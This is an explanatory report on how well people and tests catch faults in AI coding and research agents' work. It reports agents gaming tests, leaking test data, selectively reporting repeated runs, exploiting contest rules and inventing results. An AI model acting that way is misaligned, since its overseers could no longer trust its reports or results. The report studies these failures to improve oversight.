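People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, a pattern researchers call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) gives the example of people searching for abnormal blood cells, who more often answer that a sample contains none when such cells are rare. Observers also detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watching, according to the summary of vigilance research in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026).

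If the same holds for code, reviewers would miss a larger share of faults as agents improve. About half of the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were faulty, so the programmers had good reason to stay suspicious. Each programmer judged only ten assertions, because people in a pilot began to lose attention after that. A researcher whose agents are right 19 times out of 20 has much less reason to expect a fault in the next result, and may have 30 results to read.

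Even if reviewers paid less attention to the work of better agents, fewer faults would get through unless the share that reviewers missed grew by a larger factor than the fault rate shrank. For example, if agents got 5 percent of results wrong instead of 20, and reviewers missed 60 percent of the wrong results instead of 40, the number of wrong results that got through would fall from 8 to 3 in every 100 results.

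The prevalence effect could also make a second reviewer less useful. The labelling study points out that people who see the same low rate of positives can develop the same bias, so their mistakes coincide. Two reviewers who have come to trust an agent may overlook the same fault.

Evidence from actual code review is indirect. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more of agents' code over time, and tested whether approval followed the date, as it should if better agents were the reason, or the reviewer's experience. In their model, it followed the number of agent pull requests a person had already reviewed. This favours habituation, but only somewhat, because each reviewer's experience grows over time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

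### Deferring to automated advice

Reviewers increasingly start from comments generated by software. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested the effect on 29 professional developers. They reviewed code unaided, starting from a review by ChatGPT, or starting from a review that the researchers wrote to cover all the major issues and ChatGPT rephrased. On average, developers kept 89 percent of the issues in the automated reviews.

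Keeping a valid comment isn't blind deference, so the 89 percent alone is weak evidence of it. It is more telling that developers given the ChatGPT review reported more trivial issues, while the number of serious issues they reported did not rise. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) adds in its summary of the experiment that the reviews didn't save time or make developers more confident. The review seems to have drawn developers' attention to the parts of the code it mentioned. If an agent's summary of its work lists three changes and leaves out a fourth, a researcher could overlook the fourth in the same way.

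Experts outside software also miss many errors in AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked AI assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. But they changed their own ratings only 21 percent of the time when the AI was wrong and 17 percent when it was right, so an expert can fail to object to an error without being persuaded by it. That distinction matters less for a researcher, because an agent's result goes into the paper unless someone objects.

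### What checking costs in working time

None of these experiments shows how much time checking takes when people do their own work with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by METR, timed whole tasks. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers knew the code well, which should have made checking easier, but any time AI saved them in writing code was less than the time they lost on everything else, including instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output.

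The first trial used tools from early 2025, and its result no longer describes current agents. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. For the ten developers from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4 percent less.

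METR considers both estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Some developers also found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while the agent ran. When a person is running five agents, the time a task stays open is a very poor measure of how long they spent checking it. To measure checking time, an experiment would have to record which task the person was attending to at each moment.

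## What does a passing test suite show?

A test suite runs without human attention, so the easiest way to keep many agents busy is to merge whatever passes. With one-hour runs, cutting the researcher's time on each check from 15 minutes to one minute would raise the number of agents one researcher can direct from five to 61. How much harm this shortcut does depends on how often wrong work passes the tests.

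A test for the earlier example, a program that has to accept dates in a second format, might supply one such date and compare the output with the expected one. A pass shows that the code handles that date, but not that it handles others, such as 29 February. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, calls a fix plausible if it passes its tests and correct only if it does what its users need on every input it is meant for. A test can also run a line of code without checking what the line produces, so even tests that run every line can miss a fault.

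Tests are most informative when someone already knows the right outputs, for example when agents rewrite a working program in another language and can reuse its tests. But researchers often run an analysis because they don't know the right output.

### What maintainers think of work that passes

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. An agent gets each report and the code as it stood at the time, and writes a fix. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have screened.

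For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests, mixed with 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted each one or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests. METR adjusted this estimate for the maintainers' strictness. They accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes, so METR counts an acceptance rate of 34 percent as 50 percent. Without this adjustment, the agents' merge rates were between a third and a half of their test scores.

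Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but maintainers turned down others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. A researcher who will run a script only once can accept poor style, so the figure of one half overstates the danger for them. The agents also had only one attempt, and METR expects that better instructions and a round of feedback would fix many of the problems.

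The tasks were small, however, and the human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average. An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests on 38 percent of them. METR's staff then checked the work for faults, missing tests, missing documentation and poor code, and concluded that automatic scoring overestimates what agents can do.

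A model's time horizon also depends on how success is judged. METR estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests and about eight minutes if the maintainers decide. Both figures are rough because few SWE-bench tasks are long.

Expert judgement is also an imperfect standard. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Le and colleagues in which five professional developers judged each of 189 machine-written fixes. All five agreed on only 118.

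### What stronger tests find

Another way to check work that passes its tests is to write more tests and run those too. These tests don't check style, so they come closer to measuring how much of the work is wrong.

In the largest such study, *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write deliberately faulty fixes that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. They ran the new tests on 11,041 passing fixes from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, and 2,184 (19.8 percent) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

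The researchers examined 100 of the rejected fixes. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others. In 53 of the 500 tasks, some of the new tests were faulty because they required details of the developers' own solution that another correct fix might not share. The researchers revised or removed those tests before counting. If they had dropped the 53 tasks altogether, they would still have rejected 1,683 fixes, about 15 percent of the original total.

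Other studies give different rates, largely because they searched in different ways:

| Fixes that had passed | How researchers checked them | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 877 from three systems | All of the project's existing tests | 7.8% |
| 584 on tasks already known to have weak tests | New AI-written tests | 15.7% |
| 11,041 from 30 agents | New tests aimed at deliberately faulty fixes | 19.8% |

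The middle row comes from *UTBoost* (2025), which found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests and counted wrong fixes only on those tasks. When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on their own 11,041 fixes, 105 failed, less than 1 percent. A low rate of detected faults may therefore just mean that the search was weak.

The first row is from a study called PatchDiff. Wu and colleagues report that the study also compared each fix with the developers' version on newly generated inputs, and that 260 of the 877 fixes behaved differently in a suspicious way. Researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and four right. They could not decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified what should happen on such inputs.

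A failed test can mislead too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 tasks, and estimated that about 30 percent were broken. Some tasks had tests so strict that many working solutions failed. Others had tests that were too weak. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while AI agents checking the same tasks put it at 4.1 percent.

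The newest models in these comparisons date from late 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so a smaller share of passing work may now be wrong, but these studies don't show how much smaller. Earlier results don't show a clear decline in that share. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 fixes by an agent running GPT-4, a much older model, which found that 12.75 percent were wrong but had passed the tests.

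Fault rates in everyday use look lower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5 percent of merged agent pull requests needed a confirmed follow-up fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human pull requests. But the figure covers only faults that somebody noticed and fixed in that time, and some of the pull requests had human review as well as tests. The study also found that the information available at merge time barely distinguished the pull requests that later needed a fix from those that didn't.

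### Missing cases

Most wrong fixes that pass do so because no test tries the input on which they fail. Yu, Cao and colleagues give an example from Django, a tool for building websites. The task was to change how Django gives a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. The only relevant test used the password "secret", which is already text. As a result, 25 fixes without the conversion passed, though they would fail for anyone whose password was stored as a number.

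The missing case can also be in a different part of the program. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django task that involved changing escape(), a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. The task also needed a matching change to urlize(), which processes web addresses in that text. The tests checked only escape(), so a fix that left urlize() unchanged still passed. Similarly, tests that check each script in a research project separately would miss the problem in Barnes's example, where a change in step 2 left the step 8 result out of date.

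### Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

The SWE-bench tests at least come from developers who knew what a correct fix looked like. A researcher's agent often writes its own tests, and if it has misunderstood the task, the tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) measured how often fixes that passed AI-written tests failed the developers' tests. The rate was 21.8 percent (50 of 229) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33 percent (58 of 176) with GPT-4o.

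Agents usually keep editing until the tests pass, and in Wu and colleagues' study, revision made the results slightly worse. After the models revised their fixes in response to the AI-written tests, more fixes passed, but most of the increase came from wrong fixes. With Claude, the number of passing fixes rose by 22 and the number of wrong ones among them rose by 14. With GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13.

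AI-written tests can also be too weak to show that a change did anything. *Merged, Not Measured* examined 30 merged changes that agents had written to make code run faster. For most of them, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code. A test that checks whether the output stays the same should pass on both versions, but it provides no evidence of a speed-up. Nine of the 30 changes brought no significant gain or made the code slower, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs the tests didn't cover.

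Using such tests as a strict filter can also discard many correct fixes. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, researchers kept only the fixes that passed AI-written tests. Just under half of the fixes they kept were correct by the benchmark's standard, and they had discarded four-fifths of all the correct ones.

### Agents that game the tests

An agent can also make a test pass without doing the task, for instance by editing the test or writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving what the score is meant to measure.

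Current models cheat at very different rates. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. The share was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests, adds 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures cover all kinds of cheating, not just cheating on tests.

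Cheating is probably a smaller problem than missing test cases with the most honest models, but a pass may mean very little with the least honest ones.

Models also seem to cheat more on harder tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen problems in an environment with the answers removed. Nearly every model still searched for the answer at some point instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to training in environments where such searches succeeded. A researcher is likely to give agents unsolved problems, which have no answer to find, but the agents may try other shortcuts when they get stuck.

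The work a project has already accepted may matter even more. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School gave agents programming exercises with a defective test, told them not to work around it, and let them report the defect instead. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports that in one experiment, 94 percent of agents broke the rule after seeing that a colleague's shortcut had been accepted, compared with 4 percent of agents that had seen only legitimate work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the defect in all 84 of its trials.

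A smaller test had a different result. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved test hack in a code repository and ran Claude Code there 200 times. No run copied the hack, but none removed it. Mawer concludes that the danger comes from a project's rules for accepting work rather than from the code agents see. The choice of model could also explain the difference, since Vaid tested six models and Mawer used only Claude Code. Either way, a researcher who merges everything that passes risks leaving an undetected cheat in the project, which later agents may treat as acceptable.

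### A correct solution to the wrong problem

Sometimes the code does exactly what the agent intended, but the person wanted something else. If the agent also wrote the tests, they will all pass.

No study here measures how often this happens, but one gives an idea of how often instructions are incomplete enough to allow it. Wu and colleagues cite an inspection of 300 SWE-bench tasks in which 10 percent of the problem reports lacked information needed for a solution, such as a required name. An agent then has to guess. On SWE-bench, a wrong guess usually fails the hidden tests, which reflect what the developers wanted. A researcher has no hidden tests, so a wrong guess about which patients to exclude from an analysis can produce a result that looks sound.

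### How many passing changes are wrong?

Suppose agents produce 100 changes, of which 70 are right. All 70 pass the tests, but so do 12 of the 30 wrong ones. A researcher who merges everything that passes will merge 82 changes, about 15 percent of them wrong.

In general, if a share p of changes are right and a share f of the wrong ones pass, the share of passing changes that are wrong is

f(1 − p)/(p + f(1 − p))

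The table shows how the result depends on the tests and on the agents.

| Changes that are right | Wrong changes that pass | Changes merged, out of 100 | Merged changes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 82 | 15% |
| 70% | 20% | 76 | 8% |
| 70% | 10% | 73 | 4% |
| 50% | 40% | 70 | 29% |
| 90% | 40% | 94 | 4% |

The 40 percent is an assumption, but a realistic one for SWE-bench. If the tests from Yu, Cao and colleagues are right, the top agent got 37.8 percent of the tasks wrong, and its fixes for 16.6 percent of the tasks were wrong but passed the original tests. So about 44 percent of its wrong fixes passed.

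The last two rows show that a test suite's reliability depends on how hard the tasks are for the agents. With the same tests, 4 percent of merged changes are wrong on easy tasks, and 29 percent are wrong on tasks that the agents get right only half the time. A researcher who trusts a test suite on routine work should therefore trust it less when the agents work on harder tasks.

Stronger tests can do as much as a human reader. In the 70 percent case, a person who read all 82 passing changes and caught half of the faults would also bring the share of wrong changes down to 8 percent. Programmers spotted faulty assertions at about that rate in the experiment described earlier. At 15 minutes a change, the reading would take more than 20 hours. Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests for about five dollars per improved task, but their method starts from a fix already known to be correct,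 which a researcher doing new work doesn't have.

Stronger tests may also reject correct changes. Suppose 70 of 100 changes are correct, and the tests pass only 10 percent of the wrong ones but also fail 10 percent of the correct ones. The researcher merges 66 changes, three of them wrong. Seven of the 34 rejected changes were correct, and someone has to find those seven or have the agents redo the work.

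Sending failures back to the agents increases the number of wrong changes that pass the tests. In the original example, 18 changes fail. If the agents fix six of them on the second attempt, and 40 percent of the 12 that are still wrong pass, the researcher merges about 93 changes in total, and 18 percent of them are wrong, up from 15 percent. Each further round gives the remaining wrong changes another chance to pass.

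Small error rates also add up when one result depends on many changes. If 15 percent of merged changes are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that ten changes are all right is about one in five. With the tests that pass only 10 percent of wrong changes and reject no right ones, the chance is about two in three. Not every fault will affect the final number, but a researcher who has read none of the ten changes can't tell which faults do.

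## What happens to research when agents' results are not checked?

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether AI models could do its staff's work. One task was to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then treated the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

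The code ran, so a test suite would probably have passed. Anyone who read only the agent's summary would have seen an exact percentage with a plausible explanation. To find the fault, a person had to look at the failed runs and ask why the answers were missing.

### Why nobody complains about a wrong result

A wrong research result may go unnoticed, because the researcher didn't know the right answer beforehand and most readers won't repeat the experiment. Errors in a website are easier to catch, since users complain when a page doesn't load.

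Until recently, crashes exposed a lot of bad agent research. On *EXP-Bench*, a benchmark of 461 tasks from 51 AI research papers, an earlier generation of agents scored 20 to 35 percent on single aspects of an experiment, such as its design, but produced a complete, working experiment only 0.5 percent of the time. A researcher directing those agents would usually have known that something was wrong. The agents that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves. The remaining faults did not cause crashes because they were in the choice of data, the comparisons and the conclusions.

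Peer review is the closest thing research has to users reporting faults, but it is a weak check. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. The conference twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. Reviews also arrive months after the work is done, when a researcher's agents may already have built a great deal on the result.

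### What experts found when they did check

Kirgis and colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to give an agent the main question of their own research and then grade its answer. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting changes in the character of the data given to a type of model that works on tables.

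Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credit, and web access. The researchers graded the resulting papers as they would grade conference submissions.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-change paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
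| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents dropped ideas after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The personas agent had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no approach of that kind could work. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

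The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers are a small sample, and the core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, the result doesn't seem to depend on one model. The team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, although this agent used up its budget in just over two days instead of leaving half of it unused.

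Epoch AI gave agents the narrower task of inventing a way to improve a language model through further training (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their methods with a human technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The technique came from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5 made no real improvement. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what such a model could do.

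Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training but still fell short of it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

The test with the pilot experiment covered more ordinary work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the output against the standard it sets for employees, with 100 percent meaning that it could safely hand over the task. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65 percent. They did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt.

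Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason not to let an agent decide whether its own result needs checking.

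A score of 82 percent is a big improvement on 65, but it may save the reviewer less time than expected, because they still have to check the whole result to find the 18 percent that is wrong.

Checking long projects thoroughly takes a lot of time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account of the study by Kirgis and colleagues, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. That is an average of more than 20 hours a run if it covers all five of the team's runs, including pilots, or more than 50 if it covers only the two main runs. The team wanted to know why the agents failed. A researcher who only wants to know whether to believe a result would need less time, though even the grading took days.

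### Faults that make a result look better than it is

Faults that make a result look better are more dangerous than those that make it look worse, because they look like success. When a result is worse than a researcher hoped, the researcher has a reason to look for a fault.

Leaked test data is the classic example of an error that makes a result look better than it is. Researchers test a model on questions it hasn't seen, because it can memorise the answers to questions it trained on. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of new questions correctly. If a fifth of the test questions leak into its training data and it gets all of those right, its score rises to 68 percent, even though it is no better at new questions.

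Agents have leaked test data on their own initiative. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* reports that in PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small language models to do better on set tests, some agents downloaded the test questions and trained the models on them, while others copied test problems directly into their code. Less deliberate leaks may also be common. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), an AI-written summary of a paper with that title, reports that most of the agents' solutions to 220 data science tasks had at least one methodological fault, such as a leak or an improper test. Solutions with leaks tended to report higher accuracy.

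That last finding makes the earlier shortcut of having ten agents compete and checking only the two best results less reliable. If leaks raise scores, each of the top two results is more likely to contain a leak than any of the other eight, so the first thing to check is where the test data came from.

An unfair comparison can have the same effect. A new method is judged against a baseline, the older method or result it has to beat. Under a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15 percent.

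The personas agent found a similar fault in its own draft, which claimed that its method of steering a model was better than a rival method. When the agent gave the rival the same amount of training, the claim no longer held. It ran that test only after an automated reviewer had rejected the draft and asked for stronger experiments. A researcher who accepted the first draft would have had a false main result, even though every experiment behind it had run correctly.

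Selective reporting means showing the results that support a claim and leaving out the rest. In Epoch's test, both agents, Fable 5 and Sol, struggled to make progress and began to repeat almost identical training runs. The results of such runs differ slightly by chance, so the best of many makes the method look better than it is. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

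Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, read their agents' logs and code and found no significant cheating. The agents began with claims that would have appealed to readers but dropped them when the evidence went against them. One explanation is that Epoch's task asked agents to raise a score, while Kirgis's agents had to write a paper that would satisfy critical readers. GPT-5.6 Sol left out its repeated runs in Epoch's test, but in the other study it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. One run of each kind is too few to show whether the task made the difference, but a researcher can't assume that a model that reported honestly on one project will do so on the next.

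The final write-up can also claim more than the data support. Owen and Bye found that both agents described their inventions in detail, though the inventions did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. In a later run, GPT-6 Astra based its method on part of the human technique without saying so. Few of the statements in these write-ups were false, but a reader would have had to check the code and logs to see what was missing.

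Cautious writing doesn't solve this problem. One of the graders, David Africa, complained that the personas paper hedged so heavily that it often obscured what the agent had done. When automated reviewers criticised the design of the experiments, both agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it. A heavily hedged paper is less misleading than one that overstates its results, but it may take even longer to check.

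Real progress and cheating can appear in the same result. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as fast as possible. Fable 5 set a new best time, but some of its apparent gains came from exploiting the wording of the rules. People had to regrade much of the work to separate these from the real gains, which would have been lost if they had thrown out the whole result.

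### Twenty tests of false ideas

A result can be wrong even if the agent made no mistake. Researchers often call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. A test of a false hypothesis therefore has a 95 percent chance of correctly finding nothing. If agents run twenty independent tests of false hypotheses, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so the chance that at least one looks like a discovery is 64 percent.

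If none of the effects being tested is real, the chance that at least one test comes out significant at the 5 percent level is 23 percent with five independent tests and 92 percent with 50. A person who runs one experiment a week takes months to run twenty, and will probably remember most of the failures. Twenty agents can run that many in an afternoon. If the researcher then opens only the result marked "significant", they see one sound experiment with correct code and a convincing number, and reading it more carefully won't show them how many other tests found nothing.

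The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test when there are more tests. For 20 tests, dividing the usual 5 percent threshold by 20 gives a threshold of 0.25 percent for each, which brings the chance of any false discovery back to just under 5 percent. The stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to find. An experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting a certain effect at the usual threshold has only about a 41 percent chance at the stricter one, and needs roughly 1.9 times as much data to get back to 80 percent.

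This correction works only if the researcher knows how many tests there were. If an agent tries twenty variants and reports only the best one, the researcher will correct for one test instead of twenty. Sol's write-up would have had the same effect. Chance alone can also produce large gains. If the scores of identical runs typically vary by one point (one standard deviation), the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, which is enough for a paper in a field where people publish one-point improvements.

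Kirgis and colleagues warn that because AI papers are cheap to produce, a developer can submit many and announce only the ones that are accepted. If each worthless paper had a 10 percent chance of acceptance, submitting twenty would give a developer an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. The developers of one system, The AI Scientist-v2, did report all their attempts. They submitted three papers for review at a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

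More agents don't necessarily raise the share of discoveries that are false. Suppose a researcher tests 100 ideas, ten of which are right, and each test has an 80 percent chance of confirming a right idea and a 5 percent chance of confirming a wrong one. On average, the tests confirm eight right ideas and 4.5 wrong ones, so 36 percent of the discoveries are false. If the researcher tested 1,000 ideas and the same proportion were right, there would be ten times as many false discoveries, but their share would still be 36 percent.

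Researchers probably test their best ideas first, so one who has fifty agents instead of one can also test ideas that are less likely to be right. If only two ideas in 100 are right, the tests confirm on average 1.6 right ones and 4.9 wrong ones, and about three-quarters of the discoveries are false. Making experiments easier to run can therefore make each positive result less believable, even though the agents work as carefully as before.

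Agents can remove most errors due to chance by repeating tests on fresh data. If they retest all the discoveries from the first 100 ideas, on average 6.4 right ideas and about 0.2 wrong ones survive. The share of discoveries that are false falls from 36 percent to about 3 percent, and the researcher hardly has to read anything. The retests take computing time and reject an average of 1.6 right ideas. But repeating an experiment only removes errors that change from one run to the next. If test data leaked into the training data, or the baseline had too little training, the repeat will confirm the wrong result.

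### When later runs build on an unchecked result

Agents usually work on related tasks. For example, one cleans the data, another trains a model on them, and several others study the model. A fault in the cleaning then affects everything after it.

Small fault rates add up along a chain of runs just as they do across merged code changes. With a 5 percent chance of a fault at each of twenty steps, the chance of at least one fault is again 64 percent. If the researcher checks every step before the next one starts and catches half of the faults, the chance falls only to 40 percent, but checking also limits how far a fault spreads.

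Checking early can save a lot of time. In the earlier worked example, each check takes 15 minutes. If the researcher skips the first result, checks the next 19 and then discovers that the first was wrong, the agents have to redo those 19 runs and the researcher has to spend another four hours and 45 minutes checking them. People who work alone face the same risk, but they usually handle the data at every step and may notice something odd, while someone directing agents sees only what the agents report.

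Unchecked results also accumulate quickly. If agents deliver 32 results a day and the researcher checks 16, as in the example of an overloaded reviewer, 80 unchecked results pile up in a five-day week. At a 5 percent fault rate, about four of them are wrong. If half of all results are unchecked and each new run draws on three earlier ones at random, seven out of eight new runs rely on at least one unchecked result.

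A researcher who can't check everything should start with the results that other runs will use. A cleaned dataset that ten experiments share deserves a closer look than a plot nobody will build on, even if the plot will appear in the paper.

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent in each project passed tasks to helper agents and was instructed to double-check what they returned. The team found five cases in which a helper invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent caught all five, so none reached the final paper. In another case, a repeat of the data-change experiment seemed to overturn the agent's conclusion until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. There may have been other cases that both the main agent and the team missed.

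Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it looks. If five agents each have a 20 percent chance of getting an analysis wrong and their errors are unrelated, all five will be wrong in about one in 3,000 analyses. But five copies of the same model may misread an instruction in the same way. In the worst case, they are all wrong 20 percent of the time. A researcher who accepts a result because every agent confirmed it may therefore have little more evidence than one agent's answer would provide.

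### Problems with a score and problems without one

Agents do much better when a program can measure success, as it can in some safety research. Several common failures of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have public benchmarks. These measure how often models deceive users, flatter them, or give in to prompts designed to get around their safety training.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten such failures. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable. The best methods significantly reduced the failures. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the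 agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't help.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the people had only one attempt at a method and choosing the agents' best methods afterwards selects partly for luck. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues guarded against this by testing the methods in ways the agents hadn't optimised for. The improvements held up on a separate benchmark, in longer conversations that probed the models' behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

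Measurable problems suit a researcher short of time mainly because one careful check of the benchmark can replace many checks of individual results. Suppose the researcher spends 20 hours making sure that a deception benchmark measures deception and that agents can't access the held-out questions. If agents then try 200 methods, that works out to six minutes of checking per method. The benchmark check can replace the individual checks only while the benchmark remains a good measure, and agents that optimise against it will eventually find any weak points.

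Deciding which research is worth doing has no such benchmark, and models are much worse at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Wang (2026) repeated the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and found that two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

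The 60 percent may be partly luck. Someone who flipped a coin for each of the 92 pairs would match the experts at least that often about 4 percent of the time. If ten models guessed independently, at least one would do that well about a third of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the twenty tests of false ideas. Such luck may explain why newer models did no better in November. The human figure isn't very high either, which suggests that experts often disagree about which proposal is better.

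Chen Yueh-Han's agents didn't need this kind of judgement because people had already chosen the problems and benchmarks. The weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues describe, such as not knowing when an approach has failed, matter more when nobody has made those choices. So good results on measurable problems don't justify accepting agents' unchecked work on open-ended ones.

### When the wrong result is reassuring

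Wrong results usually waste time and money, but in safety research they can lead people to release a dangerous system. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of agents researches whether the next is safe. They argue that even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments.

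Scientists usually discover and correct mistakes when later experiments fail or a machine doesn't work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on very capable AI can't rely on this, because a mistake might only be exposed by the release of a dangerous model. Researchers also can't directly measure how such a model would behave when it had a real opportunity to do harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. People are often bad at this kind of judgement, so human reviewers may miss the error.

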